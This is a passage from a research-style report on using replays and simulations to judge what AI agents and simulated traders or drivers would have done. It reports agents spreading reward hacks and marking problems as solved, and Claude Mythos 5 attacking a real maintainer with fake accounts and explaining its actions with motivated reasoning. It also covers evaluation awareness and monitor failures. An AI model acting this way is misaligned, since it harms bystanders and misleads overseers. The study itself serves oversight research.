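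In the interactive version, 100 simulated traders bought and sold an invented stock, choosing their prices partly at random and partly from their estimates of its value. The researchers ran each simulation twice, once with the large order and once without. Both runs used the same random seed, so every trader drew the same random numbers and any difference came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level, partly because the traders now held different numbers of shares, which changed what another share was worth to them.

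Nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without the order, so Balch and colleagues do not say which version is more realistic. They note that a lasting effect agrees better with existing models. The two versions used different stocks as well as treating the traders differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the traders' reactions.

A later simulator comes closer to isolating the effect of the market's reaction to a strategy's own trades. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) used two years of market data and added a feedback effect, in which heavy buying makes later selling more likely. Without this effect, the profit of the strategy they tested kept rising as they let it hold a larger position, but with the effect, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. They set the strength of the effect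 to match a theoretical curve, so the result is better evidence that there is a limit to the profitable size than of where that limit lies for a particular stock.

A log also omits some of the agent's competitors. Noble and colleagues found that about a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it. Many probably come from traders racing to act on the same signal. The public record shows only the orders that got through, so a replay cannot show whether the agent's order would have arrived first.

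### Simulated traders that react too strongly

Researchers can also train a model on recorded orders and have it generate the other traders' orders. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on five stocks by inserting a large purchase or sale, split into 100 small orders. An inserted purchase raises the price partly by using up the cheapest offers, which happens even if no other trader reacts. To separate this effect from the other traders' reactions, the researchers ran each test twice. The inserted orders traded in both runs but were included in the model's input in only one. In all 25 combinations of model and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the input included the orders.

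The models had therefore learned to react, but they reacted too strongly. In real markets, the effect of a large order roughly follows a square-root law:

price change = σ × Y × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and Y is a constant of about 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. In the models, it moved the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. For the chipmaker AMD, the models' values of Y were four to seventeen times the real value. After the buying stops, real prices also fall back by between a third and a half of the rise, but the simulated prices showed no convincing reversal.

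Ordinary tests of realism would miss these faults. An unaltered historical replay looks realistic because it is real data, but Nigmatulin and colleagues found that it showed no reaction. Among the trained models, resemblance to real data did not reliably predict how well they reacted.

An overseer could still use both methods, since a log replay leaves out the market's reaction and these models exaggerate it. If buying 300 shares came out ahead under both, it probably would have in the real market too.

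### Cars that keep to their recorded paths

Developers of self-driving cars often test a planner, the program that decides where the car goes, in scenes recorded on real roads. In a log replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths even when the tested car brakes or swerves. Suppose the tested car slows to 10 metres per second, and a car 30 metres behind it was recorded travelling at 20. The gap shrinks by 10 metres each second, so the replay shows a collision after three seconds, although a real driver would have braked. A log replay can also make an action look safer than it is, because the recorded drivers can't respond by speeding up to close a gap that the tested car is moving into.

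For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) selected 2,636 scenes in which the tested car leaves its recorded path and forces others to respond. When the other cars followed their recorded paths, 83% of the scenes contained a collision with the tested car. The rate would be much lower in ordinary driving, since the researchers looked for conflicts. With the best trained models controlling the other cars, the collisions those cars caused fell from 0.98 per scene to about 0.14.

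The same models did far better when they also controlled the tested car. One of them, TrajTok, caused 0.01 such collisions per scene, about a fourteenth as many, because it could coordinate all the cars. The model MTR strayed further from the recorded paths than the model CTG, but its cars caused less than a quarter as many collisions when the tested car did something new. An overseer who checks simulated traffic only against the original branch could therefore choose the worse model for the alternative branch.

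Many of these comparisons use nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan offers both log replay and reactive cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for adjusting speed to the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because their behavior is harder to model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) that the reactive cars also ignore vehicles in adjacent lanes. The researchers added a third kind of traffic, controlled by a model trained on real driving, and scored 13 planners on safety, progress and comfort. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the planners and the recorded human drive.

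| What drives the tested car | Log replay | Fixed rule | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 |

PLUTO and PDM-Closed tie in log replay but score five or six points apart in reactive traffic. The log-replay scores come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change.

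The human's score falls by 18 points because a recorded drive cannot respond when the other cars do something new. This is a problem for the control used in earlier sections, in which the experimenter repeats the original action. If the experimenter replays the tested car's whole recorded path among reacting traffic, the original branch will look worse than it was, and the alternative will seem better by comparison. A fairer control repeats only the original action and then lets the same driver or planner continue.

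### Two models of the same traffic

Researchers have not settled on a standard learned traffic model. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a different one and tested it on the same difficult scenes that Hagedorn and colleagues used. The table compares the two studies.

| What drives the tested car | Hagedorn: fixed rule | Hagedorn: learned | Peng: fixed rule | Peng: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
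| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

When traffic follows the fixed rule, the two teams' scores agree to within about a point, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the learned traffic. PDM-Closed is the best of the three planners with one version of the learned traffic and the worst with the other. In the version by Peng and colleagues, only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car react to it, and the rest follow the log, which may help explain why the recorded human drive scores so well there. Both teams showed that their traffic resembles recorded driving more closely than the fixed rule does, but neither could compare it with what real drivers would have done around a different car.

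*REINS* (2026) tests planners on recorded highway traffic. When nearby cars reacted according to a fixed rule instead of following the log, the collision rate of the paper's own planner rose from 6.12% to 6.94%, and that of its strongest rival rose from 12.78% to 15.36%. Log replay had therefore understated both rates, and it had understated the gap between the planners by 1.8 percentage points. In the scenes chosen by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, log replay produced far too many collisions. An overseer therefore cannot correct log replay results by assuming that the method always overstates or always understates collision rates.

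### When one agent's action changes the others

Interference occurs when one party's treatment or action changes the outcomes of others. The earlier formula for a single case, Y(1, u) − Y(0, u), assumes that the outcome depends only on the action in that case. With interference among *n* agents, the outcome is

Y(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where each *a* is one agent's action. Changing a₁ then has no single effect until the experimenter specifies whether the other agents repeat their recorded actions or respond.

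Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied interference among AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and not to cheat by writing code tailored to the test. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

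The gap between 44% and 2% does not by itself show that agents copied one another, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbors. Some problems might lead neighboring agents to cheat at the same time. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled how many cheats each agent saw in a record of its teammates' accepted work.

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
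|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures show why changing one agent's behavior while the others repeat their recorded actions can mislead. Suppose one of 16 GPT-4.1 agents cheats, the other 15 see its accepted code, and the overseer asks what would have happened if that agent had been honest. If the teammates repeat their recorded actions, the replay removes one cheat. If they instead respond at the rates in the table, the change prevents another 15 × (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 11.6 cheats, so the replay with fixed actions would miss more than nine-tenths of the effect.

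Comparing an agent with its teammates understates the effect of its instructions when the teammates copy it. Suppose new instructions make one agent cheat every time, and 86% of its teammates then cheat too, when only 9% would have cheated without its example. The gap between the agent and its teammates is 14 points, which makes the instructions look as if they had little effect. Experimenters can avoid this error by randomising whole teams instead of single agents.

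Replays that remove one action at a time can also miss every cause. When GPT-4.1 agents could see three accepted cheats, 94% of them cheated. Removing any two of those cheats would lower the rate only to 86%, so removing just one would probably make even less difference. But removing all three would lower the rate to 9%.

Cheating can spread among agents even when no one has planted a cheater. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the exploit spread through their shared library within 27 minutes, and the group recorded the remaining 34 problems as solved.

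### Restoring agents that belong to someone else

Unlike the customer in the refund example, software agents can be reset. If an experimenter resets a whole team of agents and changes one action, the other agents can respond to the change, so the result includes this interference.

The other agents often belong to someone else. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent negotiates the price of lamps with a supplier's agent. The experimenter can put a language model in the supplier's place and reset it as often as necessary, but still has to know which model the supplier used, what instructions it had and what it had read, because all of these can change the answer. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while most of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied the cheat, although that model cheated in only 7% of cases when working alone.

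Even a perfect copy of the supplier's agent would preserve its policy only as it was at the time of the snapshot. That is enough for the overseer to work out what would have happened if the shop's agent had refused one offer. For example, if the supplier's agent opens at £20 a lamp and takes 10% off after a refusal, refusing would have saved £2 per lamp.

Restoring the supplier's old agent for each replay is not enough if the overseer wants the shop's agent to refuse every first offer. The supplier might notice the pattern and start opening at £22.50. After the same 10% discount, the shop would pay £20.25 per lamp, which is more than it paid before. The replays would still show a saving of £2 on every purchase, because the restored agent has no memory of earlier refusals.

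### When a fixed response is close enough

A log replay can still be a fair approximation if the missing reaction is small compared with the difference between the branches. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law gives these rough estimates:

| Order as a share of the day's volume | Expected price change |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.32% |

If a log replay shows that an alternative purchase would have gained 0.2%, the result is believable for the smallest order but not for the largest. An order's effect on the price shrinks more slowly than its size, so an order 100 times smaller still moves the price a tenth as far.

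Recent trading research still relies on this approximation. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) uses recorded traders who do not respond, and acknowledges that this assumes its agents' trades have a negligible effect on prices. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), which tests an algorithm in one heavily traded futures market, describes the assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. Both descriptions are judgments, because replaying a log cannot measure how other traders would have reacted.

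Treating a small action this way is safe only if its effects fade. In a deep market, other traders soon replace the offers that a small order uses up. In Vaid's networks, only one of the 256 agents was a planted cheater, but cheating became more common every round.

Small actions can also add up when many copies of one agent take them. If 1,000 copies each buy 0.01% of the day's volume, together they buy 10%. Replaying the log separately for each copy would treat that copy's effect on the price as negligible, although the copies' combined purchases would move the price by about 0.32%.

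## Agents that suspect their surroundings are simulated

Premise 5 requires the agent to behave in a replay as it would in the real situation. Even if every stand-in gave the right response, the agent might notice something odd, such as a customer who always writes in polished sentences, and change what it does.

Simulation awareness is an agent's suspicion or belief that the services or tool results it sees are not real. Evaluation awareness is an agent's suspicion or belief that someone is testing it. An agent can have either without the other. The refund agent might think that the payment service is a practice copy that nobody is watching, or that the customer is real but a manager is grading the conversation.

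Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, expect two kinds of suspicion to bias a test in opposite directions. An agent may act more recklessly if it thinks its targets are fake, so the test overstates how often it would misbehave, but it may act better if it thinks someone is assessing its conduct, so the test understates it.

In a replay, suspicion does most damage when it differs between the branches. Suppose a recording supplies the payment service's responses after the original action, while a language model has to invent them after the alternative. The agent suspects a simulation in 5% of runs in the original branch and 40% in the alternative. It handles 80% of claims correctly when it suspects nothing and 50% when it does. If the two actions are in fact equally good, the replay gives

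original: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.785

alternative: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68

The alternative looks 10.5 points worse only because its responses seemed less real. The experimenter could reduce this error by having the language model supply the responses in both branches, but this would mean giving up an accurate recording.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

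On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and it counted 19 actions that agents had taken without permission against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted without permission in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

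In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer never did, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

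AISI said its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record. One flaw, XenoSpectrum reports, was that the instructions for some challenges prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required.

Investigators wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had seen clearer evidence that the maintainer was a real bystander. They could not test this by repeating the run, because that would have exposed the same person to the model's actions again.

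### Restarting the model from edited notes

A run this long does not fit into a model's context, so the harness periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues used such a summary in place of a snapshot.

1. They produced a summary of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They replaced wording that described real people as simulated, such as "personas", with neutral wording.
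3. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. This imitated a run in which the model had learned these things earlier.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access generated the tool results, using information from the original transcripts.
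5. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A continuation counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

The replay was inexact because a summary replaced the full conversation, and even the version without clarifications differed from what Mythos 5 had originally written. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of exactly how the original run would have continued. It still allows a fair comparison between versions of the summary, since all of them went through the same simulator.

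With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. If the true attack rate were below about 86%, 25 attacks in 25 runs would be very unlikely.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and the number of runs in which it continued fell from all 25 to 3. They stress that it still sometimes attacked, which is worrying. But Mythos 5 responded far more to a prohibition than to evidence of harm, although one of the 16 clarifications already placed the maintainer outside the authorised targets. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. The same prohibition in the user's original instructions might have worked better.

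Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

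Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers keep in their projects. Sometimes it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. In some responses it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern the researchers call motivated reasoning.

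One objection is that Mythos 5 was partly right to suspect a simulation, because a simulator was inventing everything it saw in the reconstruction. The researchers accept a version of this objection for a side experiment in which models investigated the maintainer before giving a verdict, and say it is unclear what a reasonable model should have concluded there. The objection is weaker for the main result, because Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the continuations. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although the tool results mostly counted against that view. A second model, which reviewed those results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for a link in one.

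### A hundred invented scenarios

The reconstruction covered one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the behavior was more general. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and services that another model interacts with. Each scenario named the permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts.

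| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task | Said its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the context limit before the scenario ended.

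Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation can explain only a small part of its attack rate. Even if every run in which it called its tool results fabricated had ended in an attack that it would not have made in reality, it would still have attacked in about 50% of runs. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it called its tool results fabricated in all but 11% of runs. At least 21 of those 32 percentage points, or about two-thirds of its attacks, therefore came from runs in which it had said so. Nobody can tell from these runs how often Astra would attack if it thought the tools were real. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the reconstruction for the same reason.

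Even so, Astra's attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the tools were real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. The models also grew steadily more suspicious that they were in a simulation from one to the next, so this problem for simulated tests is probably growing.

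It is often reasonable for an agent to suspect that a service is simulated, since a cybersecurity exercise may well include an imitation of a public website. Most of the models considered this possibility in a majority of runs, but all models except Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. Doubting the tool results is more serious for a replay, because the agent then doubts that its actions have any effect.

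### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic gives better alignment training (training to act as intended) as a possible cause of the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test.

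AISI's doubt is based on how often the models suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards, it identified the run as an alignment test 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models had much higher rates on both measures.

For a rough estimate, suppose a model attacks in 61% of the runs in which it does not suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If Mythos 5 suspects a test in 2% of runs, it attacks in about 60%, as observed. For suspicion alone to explain the lower attack rates of the other two models, Opus 5 (1%) would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs and Mythos 5.1 (0.3%) in about 99.5%. Awareness can therefore be the whole explanation only if these models suspected a test almost every time, whether or not they mentioned it, but it could easily be a large part of the explanation.

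Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. In a September assessment of four earlier incidents, it found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its models. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the training had not used. However, a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too.

The two organisations agree more closely about how serious the incident was. XenoSpectrum says Anthropic rated it comparable to the worst of those four, although Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first.

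### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

In four incidents that Anthropic found, agents treated real systems as part of an exercise. Experimenters usually have the opposite worry, that an agent will recognise a simulation. In each incident, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth later.

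For the three it examined closely, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them.

| Model | What it said in the original run | What happened in the restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It was on a copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | It usually continued the attack |
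| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed a lack of permission |

One run is a poor guide to an agent's behavior. The restarts suggest that the internal research model stopped by chance in the original run, but a reader who saw only that transcript would conclude that the model stops once it understands that its target is real.

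The restarts also led Anthropic to revise its account of the incidents. In July the company had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single tool results without the earlier conversation were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

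This complicates measuring simulation awareness, because the usual method is to search a model's written reasoning. A model may suspect a simulation without writing it down, or write it down because it needs an excuse. The false statement in the instructions gave the models in Anthropic's incidents some reason to think that nothing was real. It cannot be the only cause, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when AISI had deliberately provided internet access.

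Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests counted different actions, but the size of the gap suggests that neither figure shows how the models behave in general.

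### Is it the task or the environment?

An agent may suspect a test because the task is strange or because the environment looks artificial. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found a way to separate these two causes. They built a simulated version of the coding agent Claude Code to test whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research.

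In one study, researchers collected records of AISI staff using the real Claude Code, summarised what the staff had asked for, and ran the same tasks in a simulated version. Because the tasks matched, any remaining sign of a test had to come from the environment. The researchers then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

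When the researchers ran their sabotage scenarios in the same environment, the models again rated the transcripts as more test-like than transcripts of real use. The environment had hardly changed, so most of that suspicion probably came from the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of the scenarios when it could reason first, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

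Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does not harm a test if the agent meets the same tasks in real use, because it will be suspicious there too. Replay has an advantage over an invented test here, since its tasks really happened. If the damaged-lamp claim is odd enough to make the refund agent suspect a test during replay, it probably did so the first time too. Suspicion breaks premise 5 only when the stand-ins add it.

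A replay also begins with a real history, which may make what follows more believable to the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models questioned their tool results less often in the reconstruction than in the invented scenarios, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether models controlling robots will carry out ordinary instructions that a hidden hazard makes unsafe. Models that encountered the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt had to create a history by hand, placing one or two harmless tasks from the same work shift before the hazard.

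### Making the environment harder to recognise

The basic version of Petri sometimes gives an agent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages a conversation, and wrote detailed instructions for the simulated agent. Sonnet 4.5 rated their transcripts less test-like than basic Petri's in 74% of comparisons.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two further methods. In critique refinement, the simulating model drafts several versions of each action. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts, the simulating model revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the agent inside a real harness such as Claude Code, so that the agent sees the same instructions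 and tool descriptions as it would in deployment.

The researchers then asked the tested model to compare a test transcript with a real one. The table shows how often the model ranked the test transcript as more realistic. A model that could not tell the two apart would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | All scenarios, basic Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, basic Petri | With DISH |
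|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |

In coding scenarios, combining the methods worked better than using either alone. Extra computing power alone helped less. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing power to run longer tests of Sonnet 4.6 and picked the most realistic branch, this approach reached 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

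In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 still picked out the real transcript 93% of the time after critique refinement, whereas Souly and colleagues reported a near-chance result. Souly and colleagues' result came from ordinary tasks on both sides, while Ahlqvist and colleagues compared scenarios designed to provoke misconduct with everyday use. Much of the remaining gap may come from this difference in tasks, which a better simulator cannot disguise. The models were also different, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

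Making the simulation more realistic also made the simulator keep less closely to the intended scenario, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism, and changed which misconduct the tests provoked. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. In a replay, refining the refund customer this way might make her more believable but also change what she does. To avoid this, the experimenter could fix the facts in advance, such as whether she sends a photo, and let the refinement change only how she expresses them.

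### Misconduct in a suspected simulation

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that, since the incident, AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. These changes protect bystanders, but agents under test will also encounter more stand-ins and have more reason to doubt what they see.

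Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has said it is in a simulation. They note that models also said this in the real incidents, often without good grounds. OpenAI also found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. An agent that says its surroundings are simulated may therefore be wrong, and an overseer who excuses its later actions would miss a failure that can harm people. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have made this mistake because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

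The recommendation is sound for judging whether an agent is capable of such conduct, but it does not justify applying the measured *rate* to real work. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 35% of the runs in which it calls its tool results fake and in 5% of the others. If it calls them fake in 89% of simulated runs, the test measures a rate of about 32%. If it does so in 0.76% of real work, the real rate would be about 5%. The 0.76% share would probably be higher on tasks like AISI's, since ordinary traffic contains few difficult cyberattack exercises.

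That calculation also assumes that the suspicion causes the misconduct. This is doubtful for Mythos 5, because the clarifications made it say more often that the maintainer was real, yet it attacked just as often. If a model calls its targets fake mainly to justify what it is already doing, convincing it that they are real may not stop it, and a simulated test may overstate its misconduct only slightly. Opus 4.7 also attacked a company that it had correctly identified as real.

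An agent's good behavior deserves less trust when the agent suspects it is being tested. If the refund agent remarks that the claim looks like an exercise and then checks the photo carefully, the overseer learns that the agent can check photos, but not whether it would be as careful with a real customer's photo.

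## Estimating the alternative when it cannot be run

An overseer can have the shop ask some future customers for a photo and see how their claims turn out. This involves no replay, so there is no earlier run to undo. It also avoids stand-ins and the suspicion they cause, so the payment service, the customers and the agent all behave as they really do. But the trial gives only an average, and questions about anything else require a different method.

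| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Randomised live trial | How often would this action succeed in cases like these? |
| Weighting of logged decisions | How well would a different rule for choosing actions have done? |
| Bounds on single cases | In what share of past failures would the other action have succeeded? |
| Comparison of several stand-ins | Does the conclusion depend on a doubtful assumption? |

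### Randomising between acceptable actions

Suppose the shop considers both actions acceptable and does not know which is better. For each of the next 1,000 damage claims, the harness chooses at random whether the agent asks for a photo (probability 0.1) or pays at once (probability 0.9). The agent asks in about 100 cases, and 70 of them end well.

Because chance alone decided which customers the agent asked, those 100 cases should resemble the other 900. The shop can therefore estimate that about 70% of all 1,000 claims would have ended well if the agent had asked every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79%. If 540 of the other 900 claims ended well, the success rate for paying at once is 60%, which is 10 points lower than for asking. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 0.5 to 19.5 points, so the shop has some evidence that asking helps but little idea how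 much.

An ordinary log would not support this comparison. If the agent decided for itself when to ask, it might ask mainly when a claim looked suspicious, and those claims would probably turn out worse whether or not it asked.

Companies already run such trials on a large scale. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites to see no sales agent, an agent built by Tannenbaum's company, or an agent using a general-purpose model. A returning visitor always saw the same version. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with the company's agent than with none, with a confidence interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. The company has an interest in this result, but the trial measured spending by real customers rather than simulated ones.

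### Weighting decisions by their probability

The calculation changes when the probability of a photo request varies between cases. Suppose the shop asks more often about expensive items.

| Items | Claims | Probability of asking | Photo requests | Good outcomes | Good outcomes ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 250 |
| Cheap | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
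| All | 1,000 | | 300 | 170 | 700 |

Of the 300 customers who received a request, 170 (57%) had a good outcome. This underestimates the rate for all claims, because expensive items make up half the claims but five-sixths of the requests, and requests about them succeed less often. Dividing each good outcome by the probability that the customer would receive a request corrects the imbalance. Each success with a cheap item then counts as ten and each success with an expensive item as two, which gives 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

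To see why this works, let *y* be a case's outcome if the agent asks (1 for good, 0 for bad) and *p* the probability that it asks. The case contributes y/p when the agent asks and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

p × (y / p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y

which is what it would contribute if the agent asked everyone. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces this weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

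The same idea can test a rule that nobody has used, such as asking for photos only when an item costs more than £50. The overseer keeps the logged cases in which the agent happened to do what the rule would have required, and weights them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched this method for logged decisions, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) first stated it in full in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They call it replay, although it doesn't restore an earlier state or run anything again.

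"Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms" (Li et al., 2011) uses a log from Yahoo's front page, which showed some visitors an article picked at random from about 20. To evaluate a new recommendation algorithm, Li et al. went through the visits in order and kept only those in which the algorithm would have picked the article the visitor saw. They didn't need to weight these visits, because every article was equally likely to be shown. They proved that the kept visits have the same distribution as visits the algorithm would have received live, provided that visits are independent and conditions stay the same. When they tested the method on a rule that was also running live, the estimated click rate was very close to the real one on each of ten days.

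The method discards a lot of data, since only one visit in 20 matches when there are 20 equally likely articles. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) adds that this gives an algorithm that learns as it goes less chance to adapt. News articles lose their appeal within hours or days, and in that time the algorithm sees only a twentieth of the visits it would otherwise have had. This matters less for a refund agent that does not learn between claims, but a log from December may still be a poor guide to claims in March.

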